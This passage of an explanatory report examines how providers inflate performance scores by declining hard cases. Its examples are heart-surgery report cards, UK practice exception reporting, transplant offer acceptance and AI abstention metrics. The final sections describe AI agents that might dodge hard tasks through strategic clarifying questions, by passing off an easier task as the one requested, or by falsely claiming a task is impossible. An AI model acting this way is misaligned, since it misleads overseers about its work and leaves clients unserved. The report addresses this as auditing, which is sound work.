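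This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that heart-attack patients almost always stay where they first arrive. If patients sorted themselves between hospitals, those at any one hospital are not a fixed comparison group. The design can still work, because it requires only that the mix of heart-attack patients in the state as a whole be unaffected.

### How far to trust the conclusions

The design also assumes that no other change affected heart care in New York and Pennsylvania when the report cards arrived. Dranove and colleagues ran several checks. When they used only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison, bypass surgery rose by 0.98 points among healthier heart-attack patients and fell by 0.96 among sicker ones. The effects on surgery and complications remained when they allowed the two report-card states to have their own steady trend. The number of heart attacks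 among older people did not change measurably. Still, only two states had these report cards, and a sudden, unrelated change in one of them could distort the estimates.

Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run. Hospital spending in the year after a heart attack rose by about 4%, while health worsened on average, particularly for sicker patients. Because both changes were for the worse, the researchers could reach this conclusion without putting a monetary value on health. Deaths rose by 0.45 percentage points from a base of 33%, but the evidence for that increase is marginal.

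The welfare conclusion is less secure than the finding of selection. Sicker patients had at most 1.7 fewer angioplasties per hundred and about as many bypass operations as before, yet they had about two more readmissions for heart failure per hundred. The missing operations can't account for all the extra readmissions, even if each would have prevented one. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and changes in care that they did not observe contributed to the harm. The rise in spending was also no longer statistically significant when they compared the two states only with their neighbours. And the data cover at most four years of report cards, which leaves little time for surgeons to improve or for weak ones to stop operating.

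California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness rather than by operation, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that this changed who had surgery. There is less to gain from refusing to operate when a score covers everyone with the illness. However, these reports used ordinary discharge records, as federal reports already did, so they may simply have had little influence.

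### The dispute over New York

Hannan and colleagues (1994) reached a much more favourable verdict in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, which examined all 57,187 patients discharged from the state's hospitals after bypass surgery alone between 1989 and 1992. The share who died in hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78%. The patients' recorded severity rose over the period, so the fall was larger after risk adjustment, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

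In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling on access*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) looked for signs that patients had lost access to surgery. The share of elderly New York bypass patients who had their operation in another state, which might have risen if New York surgeons were turning patients away, fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Elderly heart-attack patients in New York also became more likely to have bypass surgery. Deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide.

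These results conflict less with those of Dranove and colleagues than they appear to. Both teams found that more heart-attack patients had bypass surgery, and the question is which ones. The travel figure is an average over all patients, so it could fall even if more of the sickest patients left the state. It also excludes patients who stayed in New York and had no operation.

The studies disagree about severity. Hannan and colleagues and Peterson and colleagues report that New York's bypass patients were becoming sicker, whereas Dranove and colleagues found that they became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Hannan and colleagues used a clinical database built for the scoring programme, and a hospital with a public score has a reason to record every risk factor it can find. Dranove and colleagues used prior hospital spending, which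 isn't affected by how thoroughly hospitals record risk factors but is a much cruder guide to the state of a patient's heart.

Doctors' own accounts support the idea of selection, but less strongly than is usually claimed. According to Schneider and Epstein's abstract, the 63% of surgeons mentioned earlier said they were "less willing" to operate on severely ill patients, not that they accepted only healthier ones. The survey concerned Pennsylvania's report card, so it can't contradict findings from New York, and it recorded what surgeons said rather than whom they treated. It also found that the report card had little influence on which surgeons cardiologists recommended.

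Studies that include only operated patients can't settle the dispute, because they leave out deaths among the patients surgeons turn away. Suppose 1,000 patients need surgery. 700 are moderately ill and have a 2% risk of dying within a year after surgery, and 300 are severely ill and have a 10% risk. If surgeons operate on everyone, 44 patients die. Now suppose surgeons turn away 200 of the severely ill patients, who receive drugs instead, and 20% of those 200 die.

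| Policy | Deaths among operated patients | Deaths among all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 44 of 1,000 (4.4%) | 44 (4.4%) |
| Turn away 200 severely ill patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 64 (6.4%) |

Surgery looks safer even though 20 more people die. Perfect risk adjustment would show that the surgeons had not improved, but it would not count the 20 additional deaths.

Dranove and colleagues showed that this problem matters in practice. When they applied their regressions to bypass patients only, report cards appeared to reduce deaths within a year by about one percentage point, close to the 0.7-point reduction in 30-day deaths that they attribute to Peterson and colleagues' study. The same method, applied to heart-attack patients over the same years, did not show report cards saving lives.

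The heart-attack patients are also an incomplete sample, because about three-quarters of elderly bypass patients had not had a heart attack. Surgery may have improved for that larger group while sicker heart-attack patients did worse. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, which uses New York data for 1991 to 1999, offers some evidence of real improvement. Hospitals with poor results lost relatively healthy patients to their competitors and then performed better. They were left with a harder mix of patients, so easier cases probably do not explain their improvement. Overall, the evidence suggests that report cards led to both better surgery and patient selection, but it does not establish which affected patients' health more.

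### Bounds on success across all eligible cases

An auditor who has outcomes only for attempted cases can still limit what the success rate would be if the provider attempted everything. Let C be coverage, S the success rate among attempted cases, and D the unknown share of the remaining cases that the provider would have solved. The success rate over the full population is then:

F = C × S + (1 − C) × D

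D is between 0 and 1, so F is between C × S and C × S + (1 − C). For the support agent, C is 0.76 and C × S is 0.694, so F is between 69.4% and 93.4%. The lower figure is the success rate over eligible cases, and the upper one assumes that the agent would have solved all 240 declined requests.

The distance between these worst-case bounds is always 1 − C, here 24 points. Collecting more requests would not narrow it if coverage stayed at 76%. The bounds are often too wide to rank two providers. The weaker support agent from the first example would solve 78.9% of all 1,000 requests, which is within the stronger agent's bounds, so the bounds can't show that the stronger agent is better, even though it is better at every class of request.

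The range narrows if we assume that the requests the agent declines are no easier than those it attempts in the same class. The agent would then solve at most 80% of the 150 medium requests it declined and 40% of the 90 hard ones, or 156 in total. This lowers the upper bound from 93.4% to 85.0%.

This is reasonable if the agent chooses the easiest requests in each class. It fails if the agent declines requests for a reason unrelated to difficulty, such as a legal rule that happens to cover many simple ones. The 40% figure also comes from only ten attempts, so its standard error is about 15 points, which alone makes the upper bound uncertain by about 1.4 points.

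At low coverage the bounds are almost uninformative. Only 16% of elderly heart-attack patients had bypass surgery, so bounds on the results of operating on all of them would be 84 percentage points apart. Doing so would not be sensible anyway. Dranove and colleagues avoided the problem by recording what happened to every heart-attack patient, with or without an operation. A company can do the same for an AI agent by following each request until someone solves it or the client gives up. The success rate then measures the whole service, including the people who handle the requests the agent declines.

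### Public and private hospitals

Comparisons of public and private hospitals often find differences in case mix. Akpinar, Kirwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 29 studies of cataract and orthopaedic surgery in *A systematic review of the accessibility, acceptability, safety, efficiency, clinical effectiveness*. Fourteen compared patients' characteristics and found that private hospitals' patients tended to be younger and healthier, with milder symptoms. Seven studies found better safety results at private facilities, but the patients there also went into surgery with a lower risk of complications. Only one of the cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time, described a way of dealing with such differences.

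Tynkkynen and Vrangbæk (2018) reviewed 24 European studies in *Comparing public and private providers*. The few that examined selection similarly indicated that public hospitals' patients were slightly older and poorer than private hospitals' patients and had more additional illnesses.

Most of these studies compare one hospital's patients with another's. This is not a coverage comparison, because neither group is the eligible population. If private patients are healthier than public ones, private hospitals may be choosing easy cases, or public hospitals may be attracting unusually hard ones. An auditor would need a list of everyone doctors referred for surgery and their condition when they were referred.

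The date on which severity is measured matters because patients can get sicker while they wait. In an Australian study that Akpinar and colleagues describe, public patients were more likely than private ones to return to hospital within 30 days of a knee replacement. The researchers suggested that longer waits might have contributed by making the patients' condition worse. If an auditor measured severity on the day of surgery, two hospitals that accepted identical patients but had different waiting times could appear to have selected different patients.

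Even a gap at referral could have several causes. Kruse, Stadhouders and colleagues (2018), in *Do private hospitals outperform public hospitals regarding efficiency, accessibility, and quality*, reviewed 45 studies from the European Union. They found that better-off patients had better access to private hospitals, especially in Britain and Greece, where private care runs alongside the public system and patients pay for it themselves or through insurance. Since wealthier people are often healthier, fees alone could give private hospitals an easier case mix. An Italian study in Akpinar and colleagues' review found that severely ill patients were less likely to enter private hospitals. The study could not establish whether this was because the hospitals lacked the facilities, specialised in routine operations or deliberately chose easier patients.

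### Who enters job training

An auditor can narrow down the causes by measuring the gap at each stage on the way to the provider, as in the five steps to entering the American training programme. Heckman and Smith (2003), in *The determinants of participation in a social program*, estimated these steps by combining a national survey that showed who was eligible with records and interviews from four training centres.

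Many people dropped out of the process before staff could select them. Fewer than half of eligible non-participants had heard of the programme. Among the adult men who had, only 36% realised that they qualified, so barely 12% of eligible men outside the programme knew that it existed and that they could join.

The overall figures also hid racial differences at individual stages. Black people were more likely than white people to take part. In three of the four groups that Heckman and Smith studied, this was because they were more often eligible and more often aware of the programme. However, they were less likely to apply and be accepted once they knew about it, and less likely to enrol once accepted. Staff had some influence at both of these stages.

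Only enrolled trainees counted towards a centre's score. Centres often waited to enrol people who were receiving job-search help until they had found a job, so those who never found one were left out of the denominator. Among accepted applicants, those with no work experience were less likely to enrol in three of the four groups, which is consistent with the incentive to enrol people who were likely to find work.

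But clients also made decisions at this stage. The programme usually paid no allowance, so people without other income may have been unable to attend classes. Others found work or fell ill before their training began. Fort Wayne and Jersey City enrolled a smaller share of accepted applicants than Corpus Christi, partly because they relied more on training within firms, and some applicants never found a firm willing to take them. An auditor comparing coverage between providers should therefore check that they offer the same service.

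A request to an AI agent might pass through four stages: the client contacts the company, a routing rule sends the request to the agent, the agent attempts it, and the client stays until the end. A log of these stages can show where hard requests drop out, but not always who was responsible. For example, a client may close the conversation because the problem has gone away or because the agent's first reply was discouraging.

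Heckman and Smith had the same difficulty in earlier work with Christopher Taber at a single training centre. Between application and enrolment, the pool of applicants shifted towards people who would have done worst without the programme, the opposite of cream skimming. Caseworkers may have preferred to help the most disadvantaged despite the effect on their centre's score, or the more employable applicants may have found jobs and left before enrolling.

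## Recording exclusions and refused offers in health care

A gap between eligible and handled cases does not show who left out the missing cases or why. Two health systems collect some of that information. Family doctors in the UK choose from a list of permitted reasons when they remove a patient from a performance score. In the United States, the national transplant network compares the donor organs each hospital accepts with those it is offered.

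### Exceptions for family doctors

In 2004 the UK tied about a quarter of family doctors' pay to a set of targets called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. A typical target is for the share of patients with high blood pressure whose pressure is under control. A practice can remove a patient from one or more targets, which the scheme calls exception reporting. Roland, in *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?*, gives the example of a diabetic patient who is dying of lung cancer. Nobody should expect a doctor to work hard to lower that patient's cholesterol. Roland advised on the negotiations that produced the scheme and its exception rules.

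In *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2012) obtained the reasons that English practices recorded for exempting patients in 2008–09. The shares below cover the 37 targets for which the national database lists the reasons separately.

| Group | Permitted reasons | Share of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistical | Recent diagnosis or registration; a necessary service is unavailable | 41% |
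| Clinical | Allergy or intolerance; highest tolerable dose already reached; another illness that makes treatment inappropriate; terminal illness or extreme frailty; no response to three invitations | 26% |
| Informed dissent | The patient refuses a review, test or treatment | 30% |

The practice's computer excepts new patients automatically, but staff have to identify any other patients to be excepted. Before recording informed dissent, staff must contact the patient personally and note the patient's reasons. Local health bodies called primary care trusts could audit the records.

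These codes only partly show why patients were excepted. The clinical group combines exceptions based on doctors' judgement with those for patients who ignored three invitations. The database keeps only the first reason its rules encounter for each exception. For the scheme's other 25 clinical targets, including all those that reward giving a treatment, it does not distinguish a patient's refusal from a medical reason against the drug. Treatment targets, where the reasons were least clear, also had the highest exception rates, with a median of 10.0%, compared with 5.7% for outcomes such as controlled blood pressure and 2.4% for simple measurements.

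### How many patients practices left out

In 2008, Tim Doran and colleagues reported a median exception rate of 5.3% across about 8,100 English practices in 2005–06. The middle half of practices had rates between 4.0% and 6.9%, but according to Roland, 1% of practices initially excluded more than 15% of their patients.

These rates count opportunities for care rather than people. Someone with diabetes and heart disease falls under many targets, so an exception from one of them barely changes the practice's overall rate. Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2016), in *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes*, counted people and found that almost 20% of patients with at least one of 16 common conditions had an exception in 2011–12, even with logistical exceptions left out. Their figure is also higher because they used a broader list of codes and included exceptions that the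 national database later cancels. The rate per opportunity is the better guide to how exceptions affect a score.

### What an exception is worth

An exception takes the patient out of the denominator, so the reported rate overstates how many eligible patients received the care. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2008), in *"Mind the gap!" Evaluation of the performance gap attributable to exception reporting*, undo this with a simple formula:

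share of eligible patients treated = reported rate × (1 − exception rate)

This formula has the same form as the one for success over eligible cases, but uses the share of patients who stay in the score instead of coverage. If a practice excepts 20% of its patients and reports treating 90% of the rest, it has treated 72% of all its patients.

How much excepting patients raises a practice's pay depends on two thresholds. Suppose a practice earns nothing for treating up to 40% of eligible patients, the full amount from 70%, and a proportionate amount in between. A practice that treats 60 of its 100 eligible patients earns two-thirds of the money. If it excepts 15 of the 40 patients it did not treat, its reported rate becomes 60 out of 85, or 70.6%, and it earns the full amount. A practice that treats 75 of its 100 patients earns nothing extra from exceptions because it has already reached the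 upper threshold.

For most targets, most practices were above the upper threshold even without exceptions. Doran and colleagues estimate that exceptions produced 5.4% of the clinical points practices earned in 2008–09, worth about £30.8 million in total and £3,834 to the average practice. The gain was larger in the most deprived areas (£4,093) than in the most affluent (£3,586), because practices there were more often below the threshold.

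More than a quarter of the money came from two targets, one for assessing the severity of depression and one for reviewing the care of people with psychotic illness. In 2011 an advisory committee recommended dropping the depression target, which many doctors had found unworkable. A high exception rate can therefore be a sign of a bad target or of a practice protecting its score.

Fleetcroft and colleagues compared the percentage of the maximum payment that practices earned in 2005–06 with the percentage of eligible patients who received the care. The gap averaged 13.3 percentage points across 65 targets.

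| Target | Patients excepted | Rest of the gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta blockers for heart disease | 25.2 | 22.8 | 48.0 |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes | 12.7 | 30.7 | 43.4 |
| Cholesterol control after a stroke | 14.7 | 20.1 | 34.8 |
| Flu vaccination in asthma | 18.0 | 15.6 | 33.6 |
| Seizure control in epilepsy | 17.4 | 11.7 | 29.1 |
| Blood pressure measurement in diabetes | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

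On average, exceptions made up 48% of the gap. Fleetcroft and colleagues attribute the other 52% to upper thresholds below 100%, which let a practice earn the full payment before it has treated everyone. These percentages are shares of patients, not of money, since many exceptions earned a practice nothing. They recommend raising every upper threshold to 100% and keeping exceptions for patients for whom the care is unsuitable.

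Higher targets would give practices more reason to use exceptions. Roland cites a local scheme that paid practices to meet higher targets in heart disease care, and they met them largely by excepting more patients. After the national scheme raised its target for flu vaccination, exceptions rose by 0.26% overall and by 0.5% at practices that had been further from the new target.

### Excepted patients who met the target anyway

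If an excepted patient meets the target, the national database cancels the exception and counts the patient as a success. Suppose a practice has 100 eligible patients and excepts 10 of them. Five of those 10 meet the target, as do 72 of the other 90.

| Treatment of the 10 excepted patients | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all 10 | 72 of 90 | 80.0% |
| Leave out only the 5 who missed the target, as the scheme does | 77 of 95 | 81.1% |
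| Count all 10 | 77 of 100 | 77.0% |

The scheme's rule gives the highest of the three rates, and an exception can never lower a practice's score. An excepted patient who meets the target counts in the practice's favour, and one who doesn't is left out of the calculation. A benefit of the rule is that it rewards a practice that keeps trying with a patient it has excepted.

It also makes exceptions look rarer than they are. Kontopantelis and colleagues examined individual records for diabetes and found that, on average, 48% of excepted patients met the standard. The share was 80% for having blood pressure measured but 8% for treating an early sign of kidney damage. For blood sugar, 60% of excepted patients met the looser limit and 29% met the stricter one.

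If many patients met a target that doctors had called medically unsuitable for them, the practice may have made exceptions too readily. If many patients who had refused also met the target, they may have changed their minds, freely or under pressure. For blood pressure, a nurse may simply have taken the measurement when the patient came in about something else.

### What happened to excepted patients

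Kontopantelis and colleagues also followed 2.46 million patients at 644 practices between 2006 and 2012, leaving out logistical exceptions. In the final year, patients with an exception were 61.6 years old on average, against 54.5 for the rest. Exceptions were more common in the most deprived areas (19.7%) than in the most affluent (17.3%). Simpson, Hannaford and colleagues (2007), in *Are different groups of patients with stroke more likely to be excluded*, found a similar age pattern in 312 Scottish practices, where stroke patients over 75 had about three times the odds of being recorded as unsuitable.

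The number of illnesses made the largest difference. Compared with patients who had one condition, those with four or more had 69 times the odds of a clinical exception and 5 times the odds of an exception for refusal. This is partly because each extra condition brings more targets from which a practice can except the patient.

Excepted patients were more likely to die. Among people who died in the year after 2010–11, 41.4% had an exception, compared with 19.5% of those who survived. After adjustment for age, sex, smoking, deprivation and the 16 conditions, the risk of death was 37% higher for patients with a clinical exception and 20% higher for those who had refused care.

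The follow-up shows that practices with more exceptions may have removed patients who were sicker in ways that ordinary risk adjustment would miss. It does not show that the exceptions caused any deaths. Doctors can see frailty that a record listing only diagnoses leaves out, and they may except patients because of it. Patients who refuse a test may also ignore other medical advice. Earlier research had found no link between practices' performance on the targets and mortality, so missing the targeted care is unlikely to explain the whole difference in mortality.

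Researchers can put excepted patients back in the denominator. *The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions*, a study of people with dementia, does this because excepted patients can still be admitted to hospital. It also includes each practice's exception rate as a separate variable, to test whether exceptions affect the results.

### Protection or gaming

Exceptions protect patients by ensuring that doctors do not lose money when they respect a refusal. In a Californian scheme without this protection, some practices removed uncooperative patients from their lists. Removal is worse for the patient than an exception and harder for an auditor to detect. In England, Doran and colleagues found that over 100,000 patients with asthma had declined a review, yet the median rate of exceptions for refusal was only 0.44%. They conclude that most patients accepted the care the scheme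 rewarded.

The evidence for gaming is that exception rates were linked to payment. Practices that had missed the full payment for a target in one year had exception rates 2.3% higher on average the next year, the strongest effect Doran and colleagues found. A study quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Pay for performance programs in the United Kingdom* (2009) found that a practice's exception rate was the strongest predictor of its reported achievement in the scheme's first year. A few practices seemed to have reached high scores by excepting many patients.

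Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010), in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, also conclude that the pattern of exceptions suggests gaming. They found similar signs in the number of patients practices reported as having each disease. Practices keep these disease registers themselves, and a count of exceptions would miss patients a practice never registered.

*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* reports that performance fell on several targets in practices that left the scheme, and that these practices tended to have fewer exceptions than those that stayed. The difference in performance was smaller when excepted patients were counted, so part of the apparent advantage of staying came from leaving those patients out of the denominator. The data could not show whether the exceptions were justified.

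Interviews with practice staff suggest why the pattern is hard to interpret. Campbell, Hannon and Lester interviewed 66 doctors, managers, nurses and other staff at 27 practices for *Exception reporting in the quality and outcomes framework*. Most defended exceptions as a safeguard, and only two doctors admitted to occasional improper use. But many described a push near the end of the payment year to check whether patients who had missed a target qualified for an exception. One doctor said the practice had not searched for patients on the maximum treatment for blood pressure, because it had already met the target.

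A practice can thus raise its exception rate without recording anything false, by looking for valid exceptions only when it needs them to reach the threshold. This could explain why exceptions rise after a missed target, but scores are still hard to compare, because only some practices have removed all the patients they are allowed to. To tell late paperwork from false exceptions, an auditor would have to check a random sample of exceptions against the medical notes.

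Most assessments find little large-scale abuse. Roland sees some evidence of gaming, but not on a large scale. The Scottish School of Primary Care (SSPC) finds no consistent evidence that it was widespread, though the way practices coded depression was a partial exception. The modest sums involved support this view. However, primary care trusts varied in how often and how thoroughly they checked exceptions, so they could easily have missed minor abuse.

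### Refused organs in American transplantation

A transplant programme can accept or decline each donor organ offered for the patients on its waiting list. Judging programmes by how long their transplanted organs, or grafts, survive gives them a reason to decline doubtful organs. A declined organ cannot lower a programme's graft survival figures, and if the patient dies while still waiting, those figures do not include the death.

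The American network still measures graft survival, but on 27 July 2023 it added a measure of how readily programmes accept organs. HRSA's *New Pre-Transplant Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio*, published by the federal agency responsible for the network, describes it as a comparison between a programme's acceptances and the number expected from similar offers across the country. The formula is:

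offer acceptance ratio = (observed acceptances + 2) / (expected acceptances + 2)

The expected number of acceptances is the sum of the estimated chances of acceptance for all the offers a programme received. If 1,000 offers had an average chance of 3.5%, the expected number would be 35. A programme that accepted 20 of those offers would have a ratio of 22/37, or 0.59, after adding 2 to both numbers, meaning it accepted roughly 40% fewer organs than expected.

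Adding 2 to both the actual and expected numbers of acceptances moves the ratio towards 1, and the effect is strongest when there are few offers. A small programme with 2 acceptances against 3.5 expected has a ratio of 0.73, while a large one with 200 against 350 has a ratio of 0.57. Both accepted 57% of the expected number, but chance could more easily explain the small programme's result.

The estimated chances take account of the donor, the candidate, the combination of the two, and the distance between them. They also take account of the offer's position in the match, the ranked list of candidates for an organ. An organ offered to the fiftieth candidate has usually been refused many times, perhaps because of a defect that the other variables do not capture. Without adjusting for position, a programme whose patients tend to be far down the list would look too cautious.

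A normal ratio can still hide selection. Suppose a programme receives 100 offers of good organs, of which it is expected to accept 50, and 400 offers of difficult ones, of which it is expected to accept 20. If it accepts 65 good organs and 5 difficult ones, its total of 70 matches the expected total and its ratio is 1, even though it accepted only a quarter of the expected number of difficult organs. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each level of difficulty.

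### Offers that do not count

The ratio covers only organs that some programme eventually accepted and transplanted, so refusing an organ that nobody could use doesn't count against a programme. But the ratio also leaves out usable organs that every programme refused, so it can't detect excessive caution that all programmes share.

The calculation also leaves out missed and bypassed responses. HRSA expects the measure to encourage programmes to use filters, which stop offers they would not accept. Suppose the programme with the ratio of 0.59 filters out offers that account for 8 of its 35 expected acceptances, and that it had accepted none of them. If the calculation excludes the filtered offers, the programme's ratio rises to 22/29, or 0.76, although it still transplants the same 20 organs. The filter may help patients elsewhere, because the organ reaches a willing programme sooner. An auditor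 needs the number of filtered offers as well as the ratio to distinguish this benefit from a real change in willingness to accept organs.

The network's performance committee writes to the programmes it selects for review to ask about their acceptance practices and any efforts to improve. Its first reviews used offers from 2022, before the measure took effect. That year can serve as a baseline, although some programmes may have changed their practices in anticipation. The ratio alone would be a poor guide to progress, because if every programme accepted more organs and the network updated the expected rates, the average would stay close to 1. A better test would compare the number of transplants, the number of unused organs and the share of difficult organs accepted before and after the measure took effect.

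HRSA also announced a measure of deaths before transplant, planned for July 2024. An unusual number of a programme's candidates may die even when its graft survival is good and its acceptance ratio is ordinary. Those deaths give the committee a reason to look at the programme's refusals, but they do not prove that it refused too many organs, since its patients may be sicker or suitable organs scarcer in its area. The measure would be weaker if a programme could keep a death out of its figures by removing a very sick patient from the list, and it cannot include patients whom the programme never listed.

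### What an AI audit can borrow

An AI support agent can record a coded reason whenever it declines a request. The British experience suggests recording the client's choices separately from the agent's, storing every reason that applies, and keeping the code even if somebody later fulfills the request. A reviewer should check a random sample of the codes against the requests themselves.

The company can also compare how many requests of that kind the agent attempts with how many are expected, including any that a filter diverted.

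The declined requests then need follow-up. The support agent in the earlier example declined 240. If staff solved 220 of them the same day, the refusals did clients little harm. But if 100 of those clients gave up after a week without an answer, the agent's 91.3% success rate omits a serious failure of the service.

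## Measuring refusals and abstentions in AI systems

A question-answering system can decline a question by saying it does not know the answer. Researchers study this behaviour as selective prediction. On a test, every question reaches the system, so an auditor can measure coverage directly.

### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

A selective predictor has two parts. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define them as a function that produces an answer and a rule that decides whether to give it. The rule usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. If the system answers A of N questions and gets E of them wrong, then:

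coverage = A / N

selective risk = E / A

Selective risk is one minus success among attempted. It has no value for a system that never answers.

A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is any good, lowers risk too. Plotting the risk r(c) at every coverage c gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage, and a smaller area is better:

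AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

Suppose two systems take the same 100-question test. System A answers 40 questions and gets 4 wrong, while system B answers 80 and gets 8 wrong. Both have a selective risk of 10%. The table shows how many errors each system would make at other thresholds if it always kept its most confident answers.

| Questions answered | A's errors | A's risk | B's errors | B's risk |
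|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 40 | 4 | 10.0% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 60 | 10 | 16.7% | 3 | 5.0% |
| 80 | 18 | 22.5% | 8 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 30 | 30.0% | 20 | 20.0% |

At matched coverage, B is clearly better. It makes 1 error on 40 answers where A makes 4, and 8 errors on 80 answers where A makes 18. A ties on the headline figure only because it answers half as many questions. Averaging the five risks gives a rough area under the curve of 16.8% for A and 7.5% for B. When two curves cross, the area is less useful because it includes levels of coverage that nobody would want, so the auditor should compare the systems at the coverage the service needs.

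Single scores can rank two models in opposite orders when the models differ in both risk and coverage. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives more right ones (72% against 4.95%). Neither score shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

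Two systems can be compared without matching their coverage if one has both higher coverage and a lower error rate among its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On the same trivia questions, it had higher coverage than a simpler confidence filter (30.9% against 20.2%) and a lower error rate among answers (14.5% against 23.0%). It therefore released about 26 correct answers per hundred questions, compared with about 16 for the filter. But on a second set of questions, it scored worse, on a measure that penalises errors, than abstaining every time.

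### Better answers or better-chosen questions

Even at matched coverage, a lower risk can come from answering better or from choosing better which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

r(c) = r₀ / c − G − ((1 − c) / c) × D

- r₀ is the error rate the original model would have if it answered everything.
- G is the net number of answers that the method turned from wrong to right, divided by the number of questions answered.
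- D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

System A would make 30 errors if it answered all 100 questions, so r₀ is 0.30. When it answers only 40, it declines 60, of which it would have got 26 wrong, so D is 26/60, or 0.433. Its answers do not change, so G is zero. The risk is therefore 0.75 − 1.5 × 0.433, or 10%, as in the table.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared the trained model with the original model on nine combinations of models and question sets, using a confidence threshold to give the original the same coverage. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. Of those declined using the best of three confidence measures, it would have got 84.6% wrong, so training had not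 made the model any better at choosing which questions to answer. TruthRL's remaining advantage, a risk about 5 points lower on average, came from better answers.

To work out how much of a good score comes from selecting easy questions, an auditor needs the answers the system would have given to the questions it declined. A deployed agent does not normally produce those answers.

### How common scores count an abstention

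Any score computed over all questions has to assign a value to abstentions. Zhang and colleagues point out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while hallucination rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly) counts it the same as a right answer. Accuracy minus hallucination rate scores an abstention halfway between a right and a wrong answer, and accuracy on answered questions excludes abstentions.

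Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it had declined 20 of them at random, it would have gotten 56 right and 24 wrong on average.

| Score | Answers everything | Declines 20 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answered questions | 70% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 56% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 30% | 24% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 54.5% |
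| Right answers minus wrong answers | 40 | 32 |

Both versions of the hallucination rate improve, even though the model did not choose sensibly which questions to decline. The version in the fourth row improves much more because each right answer the model withholds also adds a question to that rate's denominator, which grows here from 30 to 44.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September, the model attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. It got 67.2% of all questions right and answered wrongly on 72.6% of the rest. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, got 65.4% right and answered wrongly on 63.6% of the rest. These figures imply about 23.8 wrong answers per hundred questions for the new model and 22.0 for the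 old, so the new model gave about 1.8 more right answers per hundred and about 1.8 more wrong ones. Right minus wrong is therefore 43.4 for both, which fits the tie that Artificial Analysis reports on the test's net score.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the company's overall index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, the model that starts declining 20 random questions would lose 1.4 index points for accuracy and gain 2.3 for fewer hallucinations, so its index score would rise by about 0.9. A model that already abstains often would gain less, but readers still need the attempt rate to interpret the index. Random abstention would instead lower the net score of a model with more right answers than wrong ones.

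### Ways an agent can fail to attempt a task

An agent that books travel or edits records can avoid a hard case in more ways than a system that answers questions can. An audit has to count each kind of avoidance consistently.

| What the agent does | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Refuses and passes the task to nobody | Declined, with the step at which the agent refused |
| Asks for clarification | Open until the client replies; declined if the agent then does not continue |
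| Hands the task to a person or another system | Deferred, with the recipient and the eventual outcome |
| Runs out of time or steps | Attempted and unfinished; stays in the denominator |
| Delivers part of the work | Attempted, with the share of the requested parts it delivered |
| Does an easier task and presents it as the one requested | Attempted and failed, even if the easier task is done well |

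Refusals are hard to count because the result depends on how they are detected and which runs are eligible. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents on computer-security tasks, looks at turns where the agent uses no tool and searches the text for phrases that apologize, express inability or mention policy. It also counts any reply that the model's provider filters out. The text search would miss an agent that declines in unexpected words. On one of the study's two benchmarks, only failed runs can be refusals. On the other, any matching turn counts, so a run can count as a refusal and still earn points. The first benchmark counts refused runs as failures in its headline score, which removes the incentive to refuse.

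*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, measures refusals at the first step separately from refusals at any point in the task. For an ordinary service, a late refusal can be worse than an early one because the agent may already have changed something.

Asking for clarification is often the right response to an incomplete request, but an agent could also use it to avoid hard cases. If clients with difficult problems give up after a third question, and the operator removes abandoned tasks from the score, the success rate rises. The auditor should therefore compare how often clients abandon easy and hard tasks after the agent asks for clarification.

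Artificial Analysis has written rules for several of the other cases. On a test of questions about long documents, it scores every model out of a fixed 500 attempts and counts errors and missing attempts as zero. On a coding test, it grades whatever the agent has produced when time runs out. On a test of office projects, an agent can use a tool to abandon a task and give a reason, but is told to do so only when the task is impossible. This gives the auditor a list of declined tasks, but an agent can still avoid a difficult task by claiming it is impossible, so the auditor needs to check a sample of the reasons.

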